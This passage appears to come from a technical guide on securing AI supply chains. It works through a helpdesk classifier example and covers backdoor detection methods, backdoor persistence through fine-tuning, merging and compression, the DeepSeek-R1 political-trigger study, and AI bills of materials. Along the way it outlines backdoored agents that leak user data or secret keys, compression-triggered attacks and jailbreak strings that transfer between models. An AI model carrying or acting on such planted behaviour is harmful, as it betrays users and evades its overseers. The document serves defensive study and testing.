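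A scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A tester therefore has many more chances of success, though models vary in how closely the input must match the trigger.

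The tests favoured the scanner in some ways. Half of the training examples for the fixed-answer task were poisoned, which probably made them easier for the models to memorise. Another team used a much smaller share of poisoned examples for its own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. The last step also requires some idea of what the misbehaviour looks like, because the researchers measured the similarity of answers for one task and security flaws in code for the other.

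Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and has not been tried on models that handle images or sound. The helpdesk vendor could use it on a base model that writes text, but would need a different method for the finished classifier.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028, in models whose planted behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

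### Examining weights and activations

A tester can also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. This usually requires a collection of similar models, some clean and some with backdoors. The tester computes statistics on their weights, trains a program to tell the two groups apart, and applies it to the suspect model.

The longest study of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically. Trigger inversion needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

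Methods developed for image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took a lot of work. The report calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem. A vendor should therefore ask which kinds of model a scanner has been tested on before relying on a clean result.

Other methods run the model and examine its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained a second network to split the activations into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, so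 the method is more useful for investigating a suspected backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

Many defences depend on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in a model's activations, and this separation can disappear in models that do several tasks. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained speech models to transcribe recordings and to estimate the speaker's age, gender and emotion. When a recording contained a short typewriter click, one backdoored model reported the speaker as angry in 93.7% of cases. The activations grouped mainly by task, and the poisoned recordings were mixed in with the clean ones.

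### Comparing with a trusted model

If a tester has a similar model that they trust, they can look for inputs on which the two models differ. A direct comparison finds too many harmless differences, because any two models trained separately will disagree about many things. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, reduced this problem by first training the trusted model to imitate the suspect:

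1. They ran the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded its activations.
2. They fine-tuned the trusted model until its activations on those prompts closely matched the suspect's. The prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour without its backdoor.
3. They ran both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts, each about a different subject, and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed.
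4. A person then reads the highest-ranked groups for clues to the hidden behaviour.

One test model quoted the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with the series. None of the 518 groups contained this exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter ranked first. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger can therefore reveal it, even if the tester never guesses it exactly.

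Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. In all eight, groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than they would by chance. The team also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor so that their method would miss it. The trigger had worked every time before this training, but worked less than half the time afterwards. They tried this with only one backdoor.

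The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The 518 groups also deliberately included a few close to the triggers, which a tester could not arrange for an unknown backdoor. The method ranks the groups but gives no clear line between clean and suspicious models. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, and a tester who investigates the top 5% must read about 26 groups every time.

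The trusted model must also be free of planted behaviour. Comparing the helpdesk vendor's classifier with its base model might reveal a backdoor added during fine-tuning, but would probably miss one already in the base model. A model from an unrelated maker is less likely to share the backdoor, but will differ from the classifier in a greater number of harmless ways. All the models in the study had between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each comparison takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

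### Watching the model in use

Before release, testers have to guess a backdoor's trigger or find traces of it. Once the product is in use, the backdoor can do harm only when an attacker uses the trigger, which gives the people running the product another chance to notice the attack.

Testers can look for planted behaviour with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations on each input and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that separated normal from triggered behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models, but warns that they may not work on other kinds of model or on backdoors designed to evade probes.

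For the helpdesk classifier, customers' corrections may be more useful. When support staff change a ticket from routine to urgent, they record one of the model's mistakes. If 20 of the corrected tickets contain the same unusual phrase, someone should investigate. The product runs on the customers' servers, so the vendor will see this pattern only if customers share their corrections. Monitoring detects a backdoor only after somebody has used it, and a single ticket wrongly marked routine might be enough to hide a break-in.

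### What no scanner can guarantee

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test will detect, so better scanners will find more backdoors but not all of them. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

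In the formal version, honest training produces a model h, and the dishonest company produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Both models output +1 for approval and −1 for rejection. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The theorems therefore do not rule out finding the backdoor by checking every possible input, but that would take far too long.

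Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which depend on what the tester can see:

- **Only the model's answers.** An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, however it was trained. Without the key, a tester cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption.
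- **The weights and training data as well.** Undetectable backdoors still exist for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The attacker uses clean data and the agreed training method, and changes only the random numbers that the method starts from. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

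Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. The second result does not cover the much deeper networks that most vendors use, although Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that similar backdoors are possible there. The theorems show only what a skilled attacker could do, and scanning is still worthwhile because it can catch cruder backdoors. A clean scan can reduce a vendor's suspicion, but it cannot show that the model has no backdoor.

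Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. For example, a company that trains a model for a client could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed method on agreed data. The client would also have to control the random numbers used in training, for example by supplying them. Such proofs take much more computation than the training, and they don't help a client who relies on the company to choose the method. They would help a vendor that downloads a finished model only if the publisher had produced one.

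Another defence is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. A small change to the input then has little effect, so a backdoor that depends on small changes stops working. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes could be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Adding a little noise is also easier with an image or a loan amount than with a sentence, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

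### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model can behave as if it had a trigger even if nobody planted one. Reese and colleagues call such faults natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor, and a scanner may flag it as one.

Intent is harder to judge when the trigger is political. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan, and gave the model each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The descriptions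 had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

When the prompt didn't say who or what the code was for, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, in some cases after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not have caused the refusals.

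The size of the effect is uncertain. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 33%. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human reviewer about whether the code was vulnerable on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about six would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. But chance doesn't easily explain why the effects were strongest for subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and it cannot explain the refusals.

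CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It favours the explanation that the behaviour was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services. That training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things in general. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

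The rates alone, 27% and 19%, do not look like a typical backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the gap was far larger: the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of prompts with the trigger and 15% of those without it. But a weak effect could still be deliberate, since a saboteur might prefer one that is hard to notice. Comparing models doesn't settle whether an effect is deliberate either. Haselhorst and colleagues found a modest signal on politically sensitive Chinese subjects in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in a smaller DeepSeek model, and concluded that their method could not show whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

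A vendor can look for this kind of fault without knowing its cause. The helpdesk engineers could take 500 tickets, change only the customer's name, country or industry, and count how often the classifier's output changes. If the classifier marks the same server failure as urgent for a bank in Canada but routine for one in Tibet, the vendor needs to fix the classifier whether or not anyone planted the difference.

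## What fine-tuning and compression leave in place

Few vendors ship a downloaded model unchanged. They fine-tune it, sometimes merge it with another model, and often compress it to run on cheaper hardware. These changes may not remove flaws in the original. In experiments, fine-tuning often weakened a backdoor but seldom removed it, and compression could trigger behaviour that the uncompressed model never showed. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards built into the base model.

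### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

Suppose the helpdesk vendor's base model has a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase. If none of the vendor's 50,000 fine-tuning messages contains the phrase, the model never makes the planted mistake during training, so training never corrects it directly. The backdoor may still weaken, because fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor shares with the model's other behavior.

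*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a step of fine-tuning affects a backdoor. Let L be the model's loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's output. Let g be the gradient of L, the direction of weight change that raises L fastest, and let c be the gradient of the loss on the vendor's clean data. One step of fine-tuning changes the weights by −ηc, where η is the learning rate, a small number. The step therefore changes L by approximately −η(g · c).

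A step of clean training raises L and weakens the backdoor if g · c is negative, strengthens the backdoor if g · c is positive, and does not change it if g · c is zero. The formula holds only for one small step, and the gradients change during training. Zhan and colleagues measured a negative value in all three of the backdoored models they first built, which fits their later observation that the backdoors faded. They also found that backdoors that started stronger lasted longer.

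Clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger and mixed correctly labelled examples of the triggering length into the poisoned training data. A trigger that required one exact length worked 97% of the time with 20 such examples and 78% of the time with 100. The success rate of a trigger that covered every input above a certain length fell only from 98% to 95%. A vendor that doesn't know the trigger can't add such examples deliberately, but a large and varied training set is more likely to include some by chance.

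### Three tests of clean fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when a vendor fine-tunes a backdoored model for a new purpose. They trained a model to reveal its hidden instructions whenever the input passed a certain length, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small for a vendor to notice. On long inputs, the model still revealed its instructions about 40% of the time instead of naming a topic, down from almost every time before fine-tuning.

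*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors in AI agents that hardly faded after further training on clean data. Agents are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. The backdoor made an agent send a user's private details to an outside server when it encountered a particular passage of text. After a customer-service agent was trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, the attack still worked in more than 90% of tests. A web-browsing agent was trained on the same dataset that had been used to poison it, with the poisoned examples removed, and the attack worked every time. The agents at first got better at their legitimate tasks, so a vendor who checked only those scores could have thought the training had gone well.

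Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors faded much more. They planted a backdoor in three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model would issue a command that sent a file of secret keys to the attacker. They then trained the models as a vendor might, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 records of successful programming work and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's attempts at tasks when they go well. The attacker's data and the vendor's data came from different programming tasks. After each stage, the team tested the models on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

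They also built a second version of each model, prepared before release so that its backdoor would better withstand a vendor's training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The ordinary backdoors worked every time before the vendor's training.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
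|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Differences in the number of updates and the learning rate may partly explain why these results differ from Boisvert and colleagues'. In the customer-service test, clean fine-tuning took at most about 310 updates, at one-tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates with a learning rate 50 times higher than in that test. This can't be the whole explanation, because the web-browsing agent kept its backdoor even though it was fine-tuned at a higher learning rate than the customer-service agent.

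The exact percentages are also unstable. In an earlier run that split the same data differently, the ordinary backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% in the table. The success rate also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a test halfway through would not have predicted the final result.

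A backdoor that rarely works can still be dangerous. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked on only 2 of 100 inputs. But if an attacker could plant the trigger comment in 50 places, each with an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 64%.

### When the backdoor faded

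In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, more training helped much only when it used new data. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model, whose ordinary backdoor still worked 20% of the time, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the rate fell to 17%. Further training on those records left it at 16%, whereas 3,100 updates on 4,871 records the model had never seen lowered it to 2%.

The new records also differed in showing failed attempts at programming tasks, and the team didn't check whether the model could still program well afterwards. The result therefore doesn't prove that novelty made the difference, but it does suggest that a vendor shouldn't expect much from repeating the same fine-tuning for longer.

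The backdoor sometimes noticeably reduced a model's performance. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming problems in a standard test, while the backdoored version solved only 20. A vendor that compared the downloaded model's score with the one its maker published would have seen that something was wrong. This check would not have worked for the two smaller models, because their originals solved none of the problems.

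### Why reinforcement learning doesn't correct it

Rewarding a model for good work does not necessarily discourage misbehaviour it learned from poisoned data. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on a customer-service model trained on examples of which 5% had been poisoned. They ran reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks and rewarded the model only for completing the task. After three passes, its success rate on legitimate work had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

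The 200 tasks didn't include the trigger, so the model had no chance to misbehave and lose reward. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked a customer's address and then finished the task would have earned the full reward. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that future work study rewards for individual steps. A vendor could, for example, penalise any attempt to send data to an unfamiliar address, but this would help only if the attempt occurred during training.

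Reinforcement learning also changed little in most of Zhan and colleagues' tests. In the 30-billion-parameter model, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 inputs, that could be chance. The rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model during the earlier run is less likely to be chance, and the researchers don't know what caused it.

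### Merging models

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Averaging a backdoored model with a clean one halves the weight changes that the backdoor depends on, so the backdoor may stop working. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Ansh Arora and colleagues found that merging a backdoored language model with similar models cut the attack's success rate by about 75% on average, even when some of the other models weren't clean.

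An attacker who expects a model to be merged with others can design a backdoor to survive the process. *BadMerging* (2024), by Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues, confirmed that existing backdoors worked poorly after merging, then described one that could compromise the merged model through a single contaminated contributor. Merging therefore offers some protection against attackers who don't plan for it, but each added model is another file from an unknown source that the vendor has to check.

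### How compression can change a model's answers

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A simple scheme rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a scale s, which gives ŵ = s × round(w/s). With a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

A toy classifier shows how this can change an answer. It adds up the weights of the words in a ticket and marks the ticket urgent if the total is above zero. One ticket contains the words "password", "leaked" and "yesterday".

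| Version | "password" | "leaked" | "yesterday" | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.66 | 0.02 | Urgent |
| Compressed | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | Routine |

None of the three weights moved by more than 0.04, but the label changed. In a model that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors mostly point in different directions and do little harm, but an attacker can arrange them so that they add up. Many full-precision models round to the same compressed model, so an attacker can publish one that answers correctly but becomes harmful when a vendor compresses it.

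Dardini and colleagues, for example, built models that translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. After compression, the models swapped many of the terms for friends and enemies, so that an enemy became an ally. The table shows the share of these terms that each model inverted.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4 format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 0% | 56.0% | 82.3% |
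| M2M100, 1.2 billion parameters | 0% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

Each figure comes from a single training run on artificial messages, and larger models may behave differently. The attack also lowered the models' full-precision scores by 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, and a strict buyer might have rejected the models for that.

The result depended on the compression format. In a separate experiment, the researchers designed the attack for 8-bit compression and then tried other formats. NLLB-200 inverted 84% of the terms in the 8-bit format, 46% in NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86% in the 8-bit format to 5% in NF4. A vendor that tests one 4-bit version therefore can't assume that another will behave the same way. Choosing an unusual format may spoil an attack, but this is too unreliable to be the only defence.

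This kind of backdoor is easier to catch than one triggered by a secret phrase, because compression itself is the trigger and the fault then appears on ordinary inputs. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the compressed models would have exposed it in all their experiments. But a test that measures only BLEU could miss it. Compressing M2M100 to NF4 lowered its BLEU score by only about 2 points, from 33.4 to 31.3, even though the compressed model inverted 85% of the terms that mattered most.

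The compression program is also a dependency. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tampered program can plant a backdoor in a clean model just by changing which weights it rounds up or down.

### A contaminated part in a larger system

Many products pass data through several models. If the helpdesk vendor added voicemail, for example, a speech model might transcribe the messages and the existing classifier would sort the transcripts. The classifier could pass every test on typed tickets and still send voicemails to the wrong team because the speech model had transcribed them incorrectly.

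Fortier and colleagues tested how a backdoor moves through such a system. Theirs had an encoder that turned sound into numbers, a connector that adapted those numbers for a language model, and the language model itself, which wrote the answer. They started from the fully poisoned system described earlier, which responded to a typewriter click. They then froze the weights of one poisoned part at a time and trained the other two on clean data, as a developer reusing a downloaded component might.

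The encoder carried the backdoor for emotion recognition but not for transcription, gender or age. When a recording contained the click, the rebuilt system wrongly reported the speaker as angry 63.5% of the time, down from 93.7% in the fully poisoned system. A reused connector or language model produced the "angry" answer in 19% and 17% of cases, respectively, close to the one in six expected from random guessing among six emotions. Neither carried the transcription backdoor.

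Retraining the connector on clean data almost cancelled the click's effect on the encoder's output in the three tasks where the attack failed, but only partly cancelled it in the emotion task. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how clear the right answer is. A recording has one correct transcript, so clean data strongly contradicts the planted one, whereas an emotion is often open to interpretation, so "angry" may remain plausible.

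The attack still worked at least 84% of the time when the researchers shielded any one of the three parts from the poisoned data and trained the other two on it. Reusing one bad part in a system otherwise trained on clean data was much less dangerous. Still, a vendor can't tell from the other parts' test results whether the attack works in its system, so it needs to test the assembled product.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

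A derivative can also inherit its base model's ordinary weaknesses. An attacker who works out which public model a product is based on can alter inputs until they fool that model, then try the same inputs on the product.

In an early study of Android apps, *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 62,822 apps from Google's store and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. Of the models, 182 were identical copies from a Google framework. Of the other 85, 43 (51%) had a structure more than 80% similar to that of a public model, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give the share as 61%.

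The researchers then attacked ten of the fine-tuned models with 11 standard methods. An average of 23% of the images fooled the app's model when they were prepared with the correct public base, compared with only 7% when the researchers picked a public model at random. In the random case, every attack failed on six of the ten models. Models closer to their base tended to be more vulnerable. Attacks on the most vulnerable one, which identified skin cancers and was 98% similar to its base, had an average success rate of 57%. The figures for individual models are rough because each was tested with only ten images.

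*Smart App Attack* (2022), a follow-up by Huang and Chen, examined 53 apps that had adapted public models and reported successful attacks on 71.7% of them. This figure isn't comparable with the 23%, which is a share of images rather than apps.

These studies are several years old and used small models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion, including the 2025 experiment with 352 image classifiers described earlier. Attacks written as text can also transfer between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made open language models ignore their safety training, and some also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers couldn't see.

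Hiding the name of the base model gives little protection if customers receive the weights, because anyone who has them can compare them with public models, as Huang and colleagues did. The vendor can run the attack itself before release. The helpdesk engineers could reword urgent tickets until a classifier built quickly from the same base marks them as routine, then count how many the finished product also marks as routine.

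### Safeguards lost in fine-tuning

Makers of general-purpose language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. This behaviour is stored in the weights, and fine-tuning can weaken it even if the new data is harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model fully complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. Adding examples of refusals to the training data made the increase smaller.

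Fine-tuning can remove a safeguard yet leave a backdoor, probably because the training data affects them differently. Thousands of examples in which the model does what the user asks train it to comply, which directly weakens its tendency to refuse. Nothing in the same data weakens the response to a rare trigger as directly.

The loss of refusal behavior hardly matters for the helpdesk classifier, which can only choose a team and a label. It would matter if the vendor used the same base model to draft replies. In that case, the engineers should give the base model and the fine-tuned one the same set of requests that a safe model ought to refuse and compare how often each complies, because the base model's published safety results are weak evidence of how the fine-tuned one behaves.

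### Testing the file that ships

A vendor should run its final tests on the exact files that customers will receive, with the same compression, software libraries and chat template. The easiest way to ensure this is to hash the files during testing and have the program that builds the installer reject any file with a different hash. If the helpdesk vendor offers a 16-bit version for large servers and a 4-bit version for small ones, it needs to test each version separately.

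The engineers need to repeat the tests after any later change to the weights, including more fine-tuning, a merge or a different compression format, and after replacing one model in a system of several. They can limit the work by comparing the old and new versions' answers on a fixed set of tickets. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 tickets, one person can read all 150 in under an hour. That person should check whether the changes have something in common, such as the same customer, phrase or kind of report being downgraded, because a few changes in one direction can matter more than a larger number scattered at random.

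Some customers will compress a model themselves to fit their hardware. The vendor's test results don't cover that version, so it is safer for the vendor to supply a compressed version it has tested.

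## Recording what the product contains and telling customers

The helpdesk vendor now has a tested classifier. If a warning about the classifier's base model appears in two years, the engineers who chose that model may have left, and the weights don't list the datasets used in training. The vendor needs a written record, which its engineers should start during development. Customers need at least part of that record, because they can't look up warnings about a model they don't know they have.

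### Finding every model and dataset

The engineers know about the classifier because they built it, but a product can also contain models that nobody at the company chose. For example, if the vendor bought a software library that reads the text in customers' screenshots, the library probably includes a text-recognition model, which went into the installer with the rest of the library.

Several searches can find such models:

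- **Source code.** The engineers search for model names and for functions that load models. This misses names that the program assembles while running, and it cannot cover purchased parts that come without source code.
- **The finished installer.** They look for files in formats such as Safetensors, GGUF, ONNX and pickle, and for any unusually large file. This is the search most likely to find the text-recognition model.
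- **The running product.** They log which files it opens and which internet addresses it contacts. This can reveal models that the product downloads at start-up or calls through an API, but only if the testers use the features that need them.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues automated much of this work in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026). Their system lists software packages before a program starts, intercepts model loading while the program runs, and records each model's hash and settings. They tested it in a simulated research environment on a program that predicts cancer outcomes, so the test doesn't show how many forgotten models the system would find in a commercial product.

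Datasets are harder to find because they usually leave no file in the product. The best source is the training program, which can log the hash of every dataset it reads. For a purchased part, the vendor has to ask the supplier. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which each component has its own list of subcomponents. If the maker of the screenshot library won't supply an SBOM, the vendor can still record the model file's hash and mark its origin as unknown.

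### The G7's list of minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which sets out what a record of an AI system should contain. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It is guidance and creates no legal duties. It lists 50 elements in seven groups, called clusters.

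The ten elements in the metadata cluster describe the record itself. They include its author, date, version and file format, the tool that produced it, and the author's digital signature. One gives the stage at which the author made the record, because a list compiled from source code may differ from one compiled from the finished installer. Another describes how components are related, for example that one contains another or largely derives from it.

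Nine elements describe the system as a whole, including its name, version, producer, components and intended use. They also describe how data moves between the components and to outside services. If the helpdesk product sent tickets to another company's model through an API, the vendor would disclose that in these elements.

The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements. Some identify each model by its name, version, date, producer, identifier and hash, and give the method used to compute the hash. The others cover its design, inputs and outputs, training, licence and where to find its documentation. The G7 includes lineage in the model's description, with capabilities and known limitations, instead of giving it a separate element. A vendor could meet this requirement with a sentence that people can read but software cannot search, so the vendor should also list the base model as a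 related component.

The ten elements for datasets cover a dataset's name, identifier, hash, licence, contents, purpose and statistical properties, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material. The provenance element covers where the data came from and how it was collected, cleaned and labelled. The last element lists the software used to prepare the dataset and any dataset it largely derives from.

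The remaining three clusters are short. The two infrastructure elements cover the software needed to run the system and a link to any list of its hardware. The four security elements cover protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities. The last cluster has two elements for performance measures, such as resistance to manipulation and the share of time the system is available.

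The working group considered an element for how far a system can act on its own but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules.

These elements add to the general ones for software, which CISA and agencies from 13 other countries updated on 29 July 2026. The general list applies to all software, including AI, and now includes each component's hash and licence, but it has no elements specific to AI. The helpdesk vendor therefore has to list its ordinary software libraries as well as its models and datasets. One file can hold both, because the two lists cover nearly the same information about the record itself. Under the updated guidance, authors should also state explicitly when they don't know something, so that nobody takes missing information to mean "no".

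### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 does not prescribe a file format. The two most common are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both can describe AI components, but they arrange the information differently.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| First version to cover models | 1.5 (2023) | 3.0 (2024) |
| Description of a model | A model card attached to the component | Fields in a separate AI profile |
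| Base model | An ancestor in the component's "pedigree" | A "descendant of" link between two models |
| Training data | Datasets named in the model card | A "trained on" link between model and dataset |
| Whether a known flaw affects the product | VEX statements in the same file or a separate one | VEX statements in a security profile |

SPDX's links suit a complicated lineage, such as one dataset that several models share. CycloneDX keeps most of the information about a model in one place, which makes a simple record easier to read. Many SPDX tools still use version 2, which has no AI profile. For most vendors, the choice probably depends mainly on which format their customers' software can import.

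### A record for the helpdesk vendor

The table shows the main entries for the classifier and its sources, with invented names and shortened hashes. The full file would give the same information in CycloneDX or SPDX and also list the screenshot library, its text-recognition model and the product's other software.

| | Classifier | Base model | Fine-tuning dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | ticket-sorter 4.2 | harbour-small 1.1 | support-messages, copy of 3 March 2026 |
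| Producer | The vendor | Harbour Research | Unknown person using the account desk-data |
| Hash | 3fa8… (16-bit), e217… (4-bit) | 91cc… | 5d06… |
| Derived from | harbour-small 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training data or source | support-messages | Web text, according to its publisher | Unknown; publisher does not explain collection |
| Licence | Commercial | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Known limits | Tested on English tickets only | Weak in languages other than English | Mostly consumer electronics; about 4% of labels wrong |
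| Personal data | Not tested for leakage | Unknown | Passwords replaced before training |

The classifier has two hashes because the vendor ships two versions. Including the unknowns shows customers where the vendor's evidence stops. Similarly, the phrase "according to its publisher" marks a claim that the vendor has copied but not checked. The vendor needs a new record for every release, even if the only change is a different compression format.

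### What 97,940 generated records contained

Tools can fill in some of a record automatically from a model's page on a hub. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much by running OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, and checking which fields it filled in.

| Field | Share of records |
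|---|---|
| Format, serial number, model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training, evaluation metrics, use of sensitive personal data | 0% |

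The generator scores each record out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every record got 20 points just for having the required structure.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear, but they don't separate information that publishers left out from information that the tool failed to collect. The zeros look like failures of the tool, because it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 publishers stated an intended use or an evaluation result. The lxyuan sentiment classifier described earlier has far more than 100 downloads, and its page gives the training time and the share of examples on which it agreed with the larger model. If it was in the sample, the generator missed both. Several of the empty fields also have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the generator writes CycloneDX files. The descriptions also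 suggest a problem with the tool, since 99.99% of records had one but nearly all were placeholders.

Publishers probably left out most of the missing licence and dataset information. Hugging Face has standard tags for both, which a program can read easily. Publishers who linked to a research paper were also much more likely to name a dataset (64.93%, compared with 35.35% of the rest), which suggests that the dataset field reflects publishers' habits. The tool may still have missed datasets that a publisher mentioned only in the text of the page. The figures for limitations and safety could be low because publishers left the information out or because the tool missed it. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of model pages with the records. The researchers inspected 100 records by hand, but they compared them with the generator's own score reports.

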